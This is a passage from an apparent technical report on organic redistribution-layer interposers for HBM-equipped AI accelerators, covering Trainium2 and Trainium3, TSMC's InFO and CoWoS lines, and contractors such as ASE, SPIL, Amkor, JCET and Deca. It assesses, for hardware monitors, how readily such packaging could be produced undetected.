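Other accounts are less definite. In their 2024 report, Patel and colleagues gave Trainium2's packaging as "CoWoS-S / R", which leaves open whether the interposer was silicon or organic. A year later they described it as organic without explaining the change. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator, competing directly against Blackwell Ultra* lists the packaging of both chips as "CoWoS-?". A published cross-section of a Trainium package would settle the question. Until then, Marvell's announcement is the best evidence, because it comes from a company that designed such a package and gives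 the number of layers.

The maker of the interposers is less certain. Marvell's announcement doesn't mention TSMC. It advertises "supply chain flexibility" and includes supportive statements from executives at the packaging contractors ASE, Amkor and a subsidiary of SPIL, but none of them says that their company builds the interposer. This matters to a monitor because a design that contractors can also build would not have to pass through TSMC.

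### Bandwidth from 2 µm lines

According to Patel and colleagues, Trainium3's memory runs at 9.6 Gb/s per pin and Trainium2's at 5.7 Gb/s. Each of the four stacks has 1,024 data lines, so the bandwidths are:

Trainium3: 4 × 1,024 × 9.6 ÷ 8 = 4,915 GB/s, or about 4.9 TB/s

Trainium2: 4 × 1,024 × 5.7 ÷ 8 = 2,918 GB/s, or about 2.9 TB/s

AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture* lists 4.9 TB/s for Trainium3 and 2.9 TB/s for Trainium2. These figures match the analysts' pin rates, but the analysts may have calculated those rates from Amazon's bandwidths, so the match isn't independent confirmation. Readers can calculate the pin rates themselves from the bandwidth and number of stacks, which Amazon states, and the number of data lines per stack, which the HBM3E standard fixes. Only the type of interposer depends on outside reports.

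Amazon's own figures for memory bandwidth vary slightly. AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture Guide for NKI*, written for programmers, gives 4.7 TB/s, or about 9.2 Gb/s per pin. The *Trainium2 Architecture Guide for NKI* gives 2.9 TB/s, which AWS rounds to 3 TB/s in a later version. These are all rated peaks, and real programs will get somewhat less.

Even 9.2 Gb/s is faster than the 8.6 Gb/s measured on the CoWoS-R test chips. If Trainium3 runs at 9.6 Gb/s, it is 12 percent faster than those chips, and it has to work at that rate for years in a data centre.

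The memory capacity shows that Amazon connected every channel, since a package with unconnected channels would have less usable memory. Each Trainium3 stack contains twelve DRAM dies of 24 gigabits, or 3 gigabytes, so four stacks hold 144 gigabytes, exactly the capacity AWS lists. Trainium2 also has its full capacity of 96 gigabytes, with eight dies per stack. If the analysts are right about the interposer, its coarser pitch did not prevent Amazon from connecting all 64 of Trainium3's channels and did not obviously reduce the pin rate.

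### Why Trainium2 ran slower

Trainium2's pin rate is about 40 percent lower than Trainium3's and below the 6.4 Gb/s of the HBM3 standard. This would be evidence that organic wiring greatly reduces an accelerator's bandwidth if the interposer were responsible, but we can infer little about the wiring if the memory was slow.

Patel and colleagues blame the memory, which they say came from Samsung. They say Samsung's HBM3E was notably worse than its competitors' and that Amazon switched to SK hynix and Micron for Trainium3. Their 2024 report gave a slightly different explanation. It said that Trainium2 would use both HBM3 and HBM3E, that Amazon had set every chip to 2.9 TB/s through firmware, and that a later version with only HBM3E might reach 3.2 TB/s. The two explanations are compatible, since a company that mixes faster and slower memory but wants all its chips to perform the same has to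 run them at the slower rate.

Trainium3 supports this view because its memory runs 68 percent faster than Trainium2's with the same package layout and number of interposer layers. But the processor dies also moved from TSMC's 5-nanometre process to a 3-nanometre one, and the design company Alchip took over the package design from Marvell. Patel and colleagues also say that Marvell had trouble designing the interposer, so a flaw in that design could have held Trainium2 back.

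The limit is much less likely to have been 2 µm organic wiring in general, because even the slower CoWoS-R test chip had run at 7.2 Gb/s, well above any data rate Amazon required of Trainium2.

### Four stacks against eight

Nvidia's B200 and B300 came out in the same years as Trainium2 and Trainium3, but they use CoWoS-L, which puts silicon bridges beneath the chips. The table compares all four, using figures from AWS for Trainium and from Tom's Hardware for Nvidia. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

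| Accelerator | Package | HBM stacks | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Per stack (TB/s) | Pin rate (Gb/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 (2024) | CoWoS-R | 4 | 96 | 2.9 | 0.73 | 5.7 |
| B200 (2024) | CoWoS-L | 8 | 192 | 8 | 1.0 | 7.8 |
| Trainium3 (2025) | CoWoS-R | 4 | 144 | 4.9 | 1.23 | 9.6 |
| B300 (2025) | CoWoS-L | 8 | 288 | 8 | 1.0 | 7.8 |

Each memory stack in Trainium3 delivers 23 percent more bandwidth than a stack in the B300, but the Trainium3 package delivers 39 percent less in total because it has half as many stacks. The higher rate per stack doesn't mean that organic wiring is faster than silicon, because Nvidia may have chosen a lower pin rate to save power or to accept memory from more suppliers.

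Amazon makes up for the smaller packages by using more of them. Its largest Trainium3 system has 144 accelerators, while Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 has 72, and both contain 576 HBM stacks. Tom's Hardware lists total memory bandwidth as 705.6 TB/s for Amazon's system and 576 TB/s for Nvidia's. For someone with a fixed stockpile of HBM, bandwidth per stack would matter more than bandwidth per package. The drawback of smaller packages is that more data has to travel between them over slower links.

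Silicon interposers don't guarantee more HBM stacks. Vardaman lists Microsoft's Maia 100 and Google's TPUv4 with four stacks each, both on silicon, alongside Nvidia's H200 with six and AMD's MI300 with eight. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) describes a TSMC CoWoS-R test package with four processor dies and eight HBM stacks on a 3.3-reticle organic interposer. TSMC built it to test liquid cooling, so it shows that eight stacks fit mechanically but not that they exchange data at full speed.

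The wiring gives little reason to stop at four memory stacks. Each stack has its own stretch of the processor's edge, so a fifth or sixth needs a longer edge and a larger interposer, but not finer lines or more layers. Yield is a better reason to keep each interposer small. If one signal wire in 10,000 had a fatal defect and each stack needed 1,920 signals, about 68 percent of two-stack interposers would have flawless memory wiring, compared with 46 percent for four stacks and 22 percent for eight. A manufacturer with mediocre yields would do better with small interposers and could still put several in one package.

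Cost seems the most likely explanation for Amazon's four stacks. Patel and colleagues describe Amazon and its chip-design unit, Annapurna Labs, as so focused on cost that their design partners earn thin profits. They also say that organic interposers cost much less than silicon ones. According to Marvell, splitting the interposer in two also saves material, because interposers fitted to individual dies don't cover the space between them, and it lets manufacturers replace a faulty die without losing the rest.

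According to Patel and colleagues, Trainium4 will have eight stacks of HBM4, which makes it even less likely that Amazon sees four stacks as a limit. They don't say what kind of interposer it will use. Trainium4 may not be a good test of organic wiring, because StorageReview's *NVIDIA NVHBM Moves the Memory Controller Into the HBM Stack* lists it as the first chip expected to use a custom Nvidia memory whose narrower interface simplifies the wiring.

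Trainium2 is the only accelerator that Vardaman lists as using CoWoS-R, and she expects Nvidia's Rubin chips to use CoWoS-L. In 2026, Marvell presented an engineering study, not a product, that connects custom memory over an organic interposer with 2/2 µm lines and nine routing layers. Organic interposers without bridges therefore remain a minority choice for HBM, and the evidence that they work at scale comes largely from one customer, Amazon.

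The gap per package is also growing. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* reports that TSMC has begun mass production of 5.5-reticle CoWoS packages with up to twelve HBM stacks, three times as many as Trainium3 has.

### A slower link between the halves

Trainium's processor dies are on separate interposers, so data passing between them has to go down into the substrate and back up, through coarser contacts that leave room for far fewer wires. In CoWoS-L, by contrast, a silicon bridge can connect two processor dies directly.

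Each Trainium3 die can read its own two stacks at about 2.5 TB/s. Requests for data in the other die's stacks have to cross the substrate. Patel and colleagues (2024) call the resulting penalty on Trainium2 slight, but say programmers may have to keep data close to the die that uses it to get the best performance.

The link between the two dies is slower because Amazon split the interposer, not because it is made of polymer. Amazon could have put both dies on one organic interposer about 2.2 times the reticle size, as TSMC did with four dies in its cooling test.

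### Thousands of capacitors

An organic interposer needs extra parts to keep the supply voltage steady. When many circuits switch at once, the voltage dips, which adds noise to the signals. Capacitors close to the chip reduce these dips by storing charge and releasing it faster than the circuit board can deliver more. In CoWoS-S, TSMC builds them into the silicon interposer by etching deep trenches. Polymer layers contain no silicon to etch, so the manufacturer has to add capacitors as separate parts.

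Patel and colleagues say that each Trainium interposer contains thousands of capacitors called integrated passive devices. They also claim that these devices make sub-micron wiring density possible, which is probably a mistake. Capacitors don't carry data between chips, so adding them doesn't add signal wires. TSMC mentions sub-micron lines only for the silicon bridges in CoWoS-L, not for CoWoS-R. Patel and colleagues may have confused the passive devices with those bridges.

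Marvell's *Three New Technologies for Custom Compute* describes the passive devices only as a way to reduce power-supply noise. They could indirectly help the memory run faster, since a steadier voltage makes signal timing more regular, but they would not make any wire narrower. The distinction matters because a Trainium interposer with sub-micron silicon wiring between processor and memory would be a hybrid like CoWoS-L, and its 9.6 Gb/s would be little evidence about organic lines.

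These parts also add a step to the supply chain. Samsung Electro-Mechanics says in Marvell's announcement that it supplied custom silicon capacitors for the package. The owner of an undeclared line would need a similar supplier, or would have to use ordinary capacitors and probably accept a lower pin rate.

### Designing the interposer

Marvell's reported difficulties suggest that the design may be harder to obtain than the tools. Marvell is an experienced chip designer with access to the best packaging companies, yet according to Patel and colleagues, Alchip had to step in to produce a workable interposer for Trainium2. They say Marvell lost the Trainium3 contract because the project took far too long. They don't explain what went wrong, and Marvell mentioned no problems in its own announcement.

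The difficulties are probably the same as with the test interposers, especially the lack of room for shielded wires under the memory. Someone planning a hidden production line could buy common lithography and plating machines and still spend a year or more developing a layout that works with stockpiled memory. Stealing or copying a finished layout would avoid much of that delay, but only if the processor dies had their contacts arranged the same way.

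## TSMC's InFO: fan-out packaging built for phones and network switches

A hidden project with a finished layout would still need a factory that can build the interposers. Many factories already make redistribution layers, mostly for phones and network equipment. The best-documented case is TSMC's InFO (integrated fan-out). According to TSMC's *Integrated Fan-Out (InFO) Wafer Level Packaging*, the company has shipped InFO packages in high volume since 2016.

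Patel notes that InFO's main variants match CoWoS-R and CoWoS-L almost one to one, except that InFO is chip-first and CoWoS is chip-last. He says this difference isn't important for most readers. It does matter when the package contains expensive memory.

### Building the wiring on top of the chips

Dillinger (2020), in *Highlights of the TSMC Technology Symposium*, outlines TSMC's process. Kao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Large-size multi-layered fan-out RDL multi-chip module packaging*, describe a similar one at SPIL, a Taiwanese packaging contractor. A chip-first line with the dies facing up works roughly like this:

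1. Test the dies and place the good ones face up on a temporary carrier, with gaps between them.
2. Cover them with epoxy moulding compound, which hardens into a disc the size of a wafer.
3. Grind the top flat until the dies' contacts show through.
4. Build the redistribution layers on this surface, with lines that run out over the compound.
5. Add solder balls or bumps, remove the carrier and saw the disc into packages.
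6. Solder a phone package to the phone's circuit board, or a switch package to a larger substrate.

The copper connects directly to the dies, without microbumps. A chip-last process must solder the dies to the finished layers with microbumps and fill the space around the bumps with a resin called underfill. Kao and colleagues consider this process more complicated.

But chip-first has its own difficulties when a package contains several dies. The grinder has to expose all their contacts at once, so small differences in height matter. Dies can also shift during moulding, which leaves the next layer misaligned. *A new approach to fan-out wafer-level packaging*, from the Belgian research institute imec, says this makes contact pitches below 100 µm very challenging, and HBM's contacts are closer together than that. Bhattacharya and Rao's *Multi-Chiplet Heterogeneous Integration Packaging for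 Semiconductor System Scaling* assigns chip-first to wire pitches above 10 µm and chip-last to pitches down to about 4 µm. TSMC has gone well beyond both chip-first limits, with chip-first packages that have 40 µm contact pitches and lines 2 µm wide and 2 µm apart.

### What a faulty layer costs

If a line builds packages with six redistribution layers and each layer has a 98.3 percent yield, about 90 percent of the packages will have fault-free wiring. In a chip-first process, the chips are already embedded when a fault appears, so about one package in ten is discarded along with its processor and memory. A chip-last manufacturer can test the wiring before attaching the chips and discard only copper and polymer if it finds a fault.

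The table shows what happens to 1,000 sets of chips in each process, assuming that the test catches every fault and that 98 percent of the chip-last packages survive chip attachment.

| | Chip-first | Chip-last |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of wiring built | 1,000 | 1,111 |
| Faulty wiring discarded before the chips go on | 0 | 111 |
| Sets of chips lost to faulty wiring | 100 | 0 |
| Sets of chips lost during attachment | 0 | 20 |
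| Good packages | 900 | 980 |

Chip-last loses its advantage if attachment succeeds only 90 percent of the time, which could easily happen on a new line.

The difference is large for anyone with a fixed stockpile of memory. If Chinese firms have 13 million HBM stacks, as AI Frontiers estimates, a chip-first line with these yields would ruin 1.3 million of them, enough for about 160,000 Ascend 910C accelerators. A chip-last line would ruin 260,000 stacks.

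Phone makers risk much less. In an InFO phone package, the DRAM goes on top after the wiring is finished, so a faulty layer ruins one processor and no memory. The package is also small, which improves yield. A defect rate that gives a 90 percent yield on 1,000 square millimetres gives about 98 percent on the 180 square millimetres of a typical phone package.

Kao and colleagues compared the chip-first and chip-last processes on wafers with lines 2 µm wide and 2 µm apart. Chip-last yielded over 98.5 percent, while the chip-first yield fell as the number of layers rose from two to five. The chip-first wafers also warped more and were missing some copper lines near the edge. The 98.5 percent figure seems to count only wiring that had already passed inspection, so it doesn't show how much SPIL discarded.

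TSMC's own results are more favourable to chip-first. Its *Off-chip Interconnect* summarises a 2021 test package with ten dies and five layers, covering 2,100 square millimetres, and reports an electrical yield above 95 percent for the connections between dies. If that yield held for HBM, a chip-first line would still ruin up to one stack in twenty, but a government with plenty of memory might accept the loss.

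### From phone processors to whole wafers

The phone version is InFO_PoP, for "package on package". Copper posts run up through the moulding compound beside the processor and connect it to a separate DRAM package on top. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Talks 7nm, 5nm, Yield, And Next-Gen 5G And HPC Packaging* names Apple's A10 of 2016 as one of the earliest examples. TSMC lists the line width and spacing in its phone products as about 10/10 µm. Slides from IEEE show a chip-first package of similar size with three redistribution layers. InFO_PoP has no HBM, and the spacing of the posts limits its memory speed.

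TSMC proposed getting around that limit by connecting many memory chips directly to the processor through InFO wiring. It demonstrated one processor with 16 memory chips and discussed a version with two processors and 32 memory chips as an alternative to HBM. An accelerator built this way would not need HBM from the factories that a monitor would probably watch, but TSMC's product history lists only a research paper on the idea.

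InFO_oS ("on substrate") is much closer to an organic interposer. It connects the dies in network switches, the chips that route data between servers. Designers split these chips into several dies as the chips grew. TSMC has made InFO_oS since 2018 with lines 2 µm wide and 2 µm apart, or slightly finer. Dillinger reported three wiring layers in 2020, and the 2021 test package, with two logic dies and eight input/output dies, had five. According to the chip-design software company Cadence, TSMC expected more than ten InFO_oS products from more than four customers by the end of 2021. None of the InFO customer products in TSMC's history, which runs to 2019, contains HBM.

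TSMC proposed a version of InFO for HBM, called InFO_MS ("memory on substrate"). WikiChip Fuse describes it as a cheaper alternative to CoWoS, with 2/2 µm lines and a maximum size of one reticle. That would be slightly too small for Trainium2, since each half of the package needs about 1.1 reticles. TSMC's history lists no InFO_MS product, and Yu's 2021 overview of the company's packages doesn't include it. CoWoS-R, which offers the same line width with chip-last assembly, may have replaced it. The yield arithmetic would explain that choice, but TSMC hasn't given a reason.

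The largest version, InFO_SoW ("system on wafer"), leaves the wafer uncut. It connects dozens of processor dies without a package substrate, and power modules and connectors attach directly to the wafer. Tesla used it for its Dojo training computer. InFO_SoW's 5/5 µm lines are too coarse to connect every channel of an HBM3 stack on two signal layers, and Yu's description of the technology mentions memory only in general terms.

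### More than a million wafers a year

TrendForce's *Facing CoWoS Shortage, TSMC's Taichung Plant Joins Capacity Support* (2023), citing Taiwan's Commercial Times, puts InFO production at TSMC's Longtan plant at about 100,000 units a month. The units are almost certainly wafers, because 100,000 phone chips a month would be far too few for Apple. That would make 1.2 million wafers a year, compared with TSMC's total CoWoS capacity of 150,000 to 300,000 at the time.

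The figure is uncertain because TrendForce (2024) later gave a lower one for Longtan's capacity, 20,000 wafers a month, without saying which process it meant. TSMC had moved some InFO production to the Southern Taiwan Science Park by then, which may explain the difference, and the lower figure may also cover only CoWoS.

Jacobs reports in *Apple's A20 Pro production is going smoothly* that Apple plans about 200 million phones in its 2026 generation. The IEEE slides show 325 packages on a 300 mm wafer, so those phones would need about 615,000 wafers. TSMC would take two and a half years to package them at 20,000 wafers a month, so by this rough estimate its total capacity for phone chips must be well above that lower figure.

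Patel says Apple's iPhone and Mac chips are the most common InFO products, and also lists other phone chips, communications equipment, accelerators and network switches. Cisco uses Samsung's fan-out process for some of its switches.

TSMC sometimes makes these products in the same plant. When it opened its plant at Zhunan, TSMC (2023) said it could "flexibly allocate capacity" there among InFO, CoWoS and chip stacking. AnandTech's *TSMC to Build $2.87 Billion Facility For Advanced Chip Packaging* gives the plant's capacity as about a million wafers a year. A monitor who knew how many lithography machines such a plant had would not know how many of them were used to make accelerators.

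The phone business is also so large that a small part of its capacity would be enough for a major AI project. Anthropic's Trainium2 cluster needed 800,000 interposers. At about 50 interposers of 1,000 square millimetres per wafer, that is some 16,000 wafers before any losses, or a little over 1 percent of the 1.2 million wafers reported for Longtan. Six layers take about twice as many machine passes as three, so the share of machine time would be closer to 3 percent. A factory could lose that much time to ordinary maintenance, and a monitor who compared the machines with the declared output might not notice the difference.

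### Converting a phone line

To make interposers, a factory that makes phone packages would need finer lines, more layers, better inspection and, to protect the memory, a chip-last process.

The lines seem to be the easier part, at least for TSMC. In its 2021 paper, TSMC said that InFO_oS can use the same tools, materials and manufacturing capacity as the rest of the InFO family, even though its lines are a fifth as wide as those in phone packages. In 2018, TSMC made 2 µm lines with 1 µm gaps using an ultraviolet lithography tool and polishing, and said that existing fan-out processes "can be readily extended" to such wiring. These are TSMC's own claims, and another company's production line, if built for 10 µm lines and gaps, may have lithography machines that can't print 2 µm lines.

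Inspection also has to improve. A 3 µm speck of metal is harmless in the middle of a 10 µm gap, but it shorts two wires 2 µm apart. Chip-last assembly saves nothing unless the manufacturer finds such specks before attaching the chips.

Attaching the chips last is probably harder. Patel says soldering chips face down is extremely common, but in 2022 only TSMC, Samsung, Intel, Amkor and ASE did it in very high volumes for logic chips at contact pitches under 100 µm. *Assembly challenges and approaches for 2.5D chiplet based system*, a paper from A*STAR, lists warped wafers, open solder joints and bubbles in the underfill among the main problems. If a wafer warps too much, some solder bumps never touch their pads.

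SPIL's work shows that an experienced contractor can solve these problems. Kao and colleagues reduced warping in a six-layer wafer by 39 percent by using a thicker glass carrier that expanded less when heated. They kept the contact surface's height variation within 4 µm across the module, and the finished packages passed 1,000 temperature cycles. But the modules contained three processor dies and no HBM. Kao and colleagues also don't say how long development took.

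The CoWoS shortage of 2023 suggests that converting InFO lines to CoWoS is difficult even for TSMC. The company had several times more InFO capacity than CoWoS capacity, but its chief executive didn't expect supply to ease until 2024, probably towards the end of the year. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Accelerates Expansion of Advanced Packaging Facilities* reports that TSMC moved some InFO production away from Longtan and asked suppliers for almost 30 sets of new tools. If InFO lines had been easy to convert, TSMC could have used them instead of ordering new tools. This is weak evidence about organic interposers, though, because most customers then wanted silicon ones and Apple still needed its phone chips.

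For the iPhone 18, however, TSMC is replacing InFO with a package called WMCM (wafer-level multi-chip module), which places the processor and its DRAM side by side on redistribution layers. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expands WMCM Packaging for Apple* (2026) says TSMC is adding capacity mainly by upgrading existing InFO equipment at Longtan and is also building a new line at Chiayi. Investors estimate that capacity will reach about 60,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and over 120,000 in 2027.

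If that is right, TSMC can convert a packaging line for phone chips to connect processors to memory through organic wiring. TrendForce (2025) describes WMCM as a hybrid of InFO and CoWoS, and the journalist Tim Culpan has called it roughly "CoWoS for mobile". None of these reports says whether TSMC attaches the chips last.

The wiring is also much less demanding than HBM's. MacRumors' *Leaked A20 Pro Image Hints at iPhone 18 Pro Performance Gains* (2026) describes an unconfirmed design with a 96-bit memory bus, less than a tenth as wide as that of one HBM3 stack. Its data lines would fit into about 2 mm of a single layer at 10/10 µm line/space. A converted WMCM production line could therefore still make wiring too coarse for HBM.

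With WMCM, phone packages will also have memory beside the processor on redistribution layers, so a monitor won't be able to use that layout to identify an AI package. HBM stacks and a much larger package would still identify one, but only an inspector inside the plant could see them. TSMC hasn't published how many machines it had to replace at Longtan, which would be the best available measure of how hard conversion is.

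## RDL interposers from packaging contractors: ASE, SPIL, Amkor and JCET

Packaging contractors also make redistribution layers, and at least four of them offer organic interposers with lines and spaces of about 2 µm. A monitor that posted inspectors only at TSMC's packaging plants would therefore miss these suppliers. ASE and SPIL are Taiwanese and have had the same parent company since 2018, though they sell separate platforms. Amkor has its headquarters in the United States and does much of its advanced packaging in South Korea. JCET is China's largest packaging contractor. In a 2021 Intel study, *Die-to-Die Interconnect Design and Simulation for 2.3D Organic Interposer Package*, Muir, Waidhas and colleagues reported that all the major contractors and chip foundries were already developing such interposers.

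All four contractors advertise their interposers for HBM, but their evidence varies a lot. The best evidence is a shipping product. A simulation shows only that a design could work. A test vehicle is a real package, often with dummy chips, that a company builds to try out a process. Qualification means samples survived standard stress tests, such as a thousand cycles of heating and cooling.

### ASE: a test package with two memory stacks

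ASE calls its platform FOCoS, for "fan-out chip on substrate". According to Chip Scale Review (2022), the chip-first version has been in mass production since 2016, but ASE had difficulty with more than six layers and with lines finer than 1/1 µm. The chip-last version is the relevant one for expensive memory. *A Production Worthy Fan Out Solution* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) reported that an eight-chip test vehicle using the chip-last version had passed qualification and that ASE had set up a production line.

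ASE has also built a chip-last test vehicle with one processor die and two HBM stacks, connected by 2/2 µm lines. Analysts describe the same arrangement on each half of Amazon's Trainium package. The test vehicle is good evidence that ASE can assemble such a package, but it does not show that the memory runs at full speed.

ASE's press release *FOCoS Advancements* gives the platform's limits as five layers, 1.5/1.5 µm lines and spaces, and a module of 34 by 50 millimetres, or about two reticles. These are marketing figures, and a customer may not be able to get the finest lines, the most layers and the largest size in the same package. *Fine-Line RDL Structure Analysis of Fan-Out Chip-on-Substrate Platform* notes that FOCoS needs additional layers to reach the high memory bandwidth of HBM, and that the extra layers make manufacturing harder. For customers who need denser wiring, ASE sells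 a version with silicon bridges, whose lines are 0.6 µm wide.

### SPIL: a simulated HBM bus

SPIL has mass-produced its platform, the fan-out multi-chip module (FO-MCM), for network switches. Kao and colleagues tested a six-layer module without memory that covers 2,000 square millimetres, or 2.3 reticles.

SPIL's evidence for HBM is a simulation that its engineers published in Chip Scale Review (2023). They modelled a bus about 4 millimetres long with 1,700 signal lines, roughly the number HBM2 requires, in a strip 6 millimetres wide, or 283 signals per millimetre. Fitting HBM3's 1,920 signals into the same strip would take 320 per millimetre, close to the 329 in the crowded part of Kudo and colleagues' layout.

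To pass, the simulated eye had to stay clear of a mask that was 0.7 of a bit period wide (109 picoseconds at HBM3's 6.4 Gb/s) and spanned 30 to 70 percent of the supply voltage. The engineers compared two ways of arranging the wires.

In the plain arrangement, signal lines run side by side on the first and third layers, with a ground layer between them and a fourth layer for power. With 2 µm lines and 2 µm gaps, crosstalk was too large for either HBM2 or HBM3. The design met both requirements when the engineers increased one of the two dimensions to 4 µm, which increased the pitch from 4 to 6 µm. The article is unclear about whether they widened the lines or the gaps, but wider gaps would reduce crosstalk more.

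The other arrangement alternates signal and ground lines within each layer. With this shielding, 2/2 µm lines met the requirements for both HBM2 and HBM3. But the engineers say the routing takes more area and is much harder than with plain lines.

The wire-density formula shows why. The table applies it to SPIL's 6-millimetre strip.

| Arrangement | Signals per layer | Signal layers for 1,700 signals | Signal layers for HBM3's 1,920 | SPIL's result for HBM2 and HBM3 |
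|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lines, 4 µm pitch | 1,500 | 2 | 2 | Too much crosstalk |
| Plain lines, 6 µm pitch | 1,000 | 2 | 2 | Passes |
| Alternating ground, 4 µm pitch | 750 | 3 | 3 | Passes |

SPIL also says that one layer can carry at most 750 signals with alternating grounds. It recommends five layers: two for signals, two for ground and one for power. Two signal layers would carry only 1,500 signals, 200 fewer than the design needs. The engineers seem to recognise this, because they add that the signals need up to three layers. They also offset the signals in one layer from those in the next, so that each signal has a ground nearby. If the design uses three signal layers and keeps both ground layers and the power layer, it needs six layers, the number analysts report for Trainium and the most SPIL has demonstrated.

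The HBM3 result is probably optimistic because SPIL simulated a 4-millimetre bus, while the same article puts the distance between an HBM3 stack and the processor's interface at about 6 millimetres. If the lines lost 0.38 dB per millimetre, as in TSMC's CoWoS-R, about 84 percent of the voltage would remain after 4 millimetres and 77 percent after 6. The longer wires would also pick up more crosstalk.

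Still, the main finding, that 2/2 µm lines need shielding, is credible because it fits the results from both Dai Nippon Printing and TSMC, which have opposite commercial interests.

The engineers also estimate that capacitors in the two usual positions reduce power-supply noise by about 15 percent. Adding capacitors in a third position, which they consider comparable to the trench capacitors in a silicon interposer, brings the estimated reduction to 30 percent. The designer can use ordinary ceramic capacitors or silicon ones, so an undeclared line would depend less on a supplier of custom silicon capacitors like the one Marvell used.

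The SPIL engineers describe the platform as of 2023 as mature for joining similar silicon chips, and mention that customers were also starting to ask for HBM.

Kao and colleagues point out that chip-last assembly also lets a contractor build the interposers before the processor wafers arrive, which shortens the time to a finished package. An undeclared line could likewise stockpile interposers for months before it received any processors or memory stacks. An inspector who tracked only the chips would not find the line during that time.

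### Amkor: qualified in 2023, in production for CPUs

Amkor's S-SWIFT has up to six copper layers, each 3 µm thick, with 2 µm lines and spaces. In the presentation *Chiplets Integration*, Amkor managers Kelly, Hiner and Scott (2023) reported that versions with four and six layers had passed qualification, and that Amkor planned to add capacity in 2024 and start production in 2025. The six-layer version survived 5,000 temperature cycles, five times as many as SPIL's module. The slides don't give a maximum interposer size.

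They do show that Amkor expected customers to use S-SWIFT to join two to ten smaller processor dies. They list HBM as a reason to choose a silicon interposer instead. Amkor's *Readying the supply chain for chiplets and heterogeneous integration* (2024) identifies HBM products as the main use of silicon interposers. Amkor buys these interposers as wafers from foundries and has assembled them in high volume since 2017.

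Amkor's sales sheet *S-SWIFT Technology* (2024) makes broader claims but contains no test data. It recommends S-SWIFT for HBM and advertises that the package "eliminates the need for an interposer". This is true only of silicon interposers, because a drawing in the same document labels the redistribution layers an "RDL (SWIFT) Interposer".

Amkor started production on schedule. Its first programme in high-density fan-out, the category in which it places S-SWIFT, reached volume production in 2025, according to TechInsights' *Company Earnings* (2026). A data-centre processor followed in the second quarter of 2026, and Amkor expected to have four such products in production during the year, according to the transcript in Statementdog's *艾克爾 (AMKR) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). But Zonebourse's *Un bilan contrasté par Amkor dont la dynamique reste positive* (2026) reports that Amkor's computing revenue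 grew by about 25 percent in the third quarter instead of the nearly 30 percent it had forecast, because production increased more slowly than planned, not because demand was weak.

Amkor therefore took about two years to go from a qualified process to volume production, even though it had decades of packaging experience and customers waiting. Customers may have spent part of that time on design and testing. A hidden project could skip some of that work but would have less experience.

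Most of this work seems to take place in South Korea. AllMind's *AMKR Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026) records that Amkor is moving other products from Korea to Vietnam to make room for high-density fan-out. Amkor expects to complete the first phase of its Arizona campus at the end of 2027 and install the equipment in 2028.

### JCET: volume production in China

JCET's XDFOI matters most to a monitor worried about stockpiled memory in China, because the memory and the contractor would be in the same country. JCET (2023) announced that XDFOI had entered high-volume production, including packages of up to about 1,500 square millimetres with 4-nanometre chips for international customers. It gave a minimum line width and spacing of 2 µm and mentioned HBM among the chips a customer could include. JCET's *High Performance Computing*, a marketing page, calls production "stable". Neither source shows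 that JCET has packaged HBM this way.

*Warpage and Reliability Study of Large Size XDFOI FO-MCM fcBGA*, a JCET presentation by Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023), lists a standard process with five layers, 2 µm lines and gaps, and interposers of up to 44 by 44 millimetres, or 2.3 reticles. For 2024, JCET planned an advanced process with six layers, 1.5 µm lines, 2.5 µm gaps and interposers of up to 65 by 65 millimetres, or 4.9 reticles.

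The reliability tests in the presentation covered much simpler packages. JCET built them chip-first with two layers of wiring and one to four dies, on modules of 1,200 square millimetres. All eight variants passed 1,000 temperature cycles, but the results are little evidence of how reliable a chip-last interposer with five layers and HBM would be.

JCET's standard process might also be a tight fit for HBM3. Its smallest lands are 20 µm across, twice as wide as those in Kudo and colleagues' layout. With contacts again 73 µm apart, the gap between two lands would shrink from 63 to 53 µm and hold 12 wires per layer instead of 15. The 24 signals that have to pass through each gap would still fit on two layers without shielding. With a ground wire on both sides of every signal, only five signals would fit per layer, so the 24 signals would need all five layers and leave none for power. The advanced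 process has 17 µm lands, so six shielded signals would fit per layer and the signals would need only four layers, leaving two. HBM3 could still be possible on the standard process if the designer accepted partial shielding or a lower pin rate.

### Deca's embedded bridges and larger panels

A large interposer with fine lines all over is difficult to make without defects. The US packaging company Deca avoids this by confining the fine wiring to small pieces. Davis and San Jose (2025), in *M-Series Fan-out Interposer Technology (MFIT) with vertical interconnect blocks*, describe the process, which runs roughly as follows:

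1. Make fine redistribution layers on a separate wafer, inspect them, and cut the wafer into small bridges.
2. Place the good bridges on a carrier, together with capacitors, and embed them in moulding compound.
3. Measure where each piece ended up, and adjust the layout of the next layers to match.
4. Build the remaining redistribution layers over the bridges.
5. Attach the processor and HBM last.

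The bridges do the same job as the silicon ones in CoWoS-L, but they can be made of copper and polymer. A defect rate that leaves 90 percent of 1,000-square-millimetre interposers usable would leave only 67 percent usable at the size of Deca's 48-by-80-millimetre example. At the same rate, about 99 percent of 100-square-millimetre bridges would be usable, and Deca could discard the bad ones before spending anything more on them. The coarser layers around the bridges would still have some defects.

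According to Deca's slides, volume production of fan-out interposers uses 300-millimetre wafers, and a move to 600-millimetre square panels is planned. A wafer holds only 11 of the example interposers, because large rectangles leave much of a circle unused. A panel has about five times the area but holds 84, almost eight times as many.

Panels would make it harder for a monitor to infer a factory's output from the number of carriers it processes. Plating and etching machines that treat a whole carrier at once would produce nearly eight times as many interposers per pass with panels as with wafers. The advantage is smaller for small interposers, because they waste less of a wafer's edge.

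Panels are still mostly in development for this kind of wiring. In 2021, Muir and colleagues described them as a future way to lower costs. In Japan, the JOINT3 consortium, led by the materials company Resonac, and the chipmaker Rapidus are also working on panel-sized interposers. Dai Nippon Printing has made 1 µm lines on a panel, but nobody has shown that a panel line can produce HBM interposers with a good yield.

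### Marvell's unnamed manufacturer

A contractor may already be making organic interposers for HBM in volume. Marvell hasn't said who makes the interposers in its 2025 package, but analysts describe Trainium2 as a CoWoS-R product, which suggests that TSMC does.

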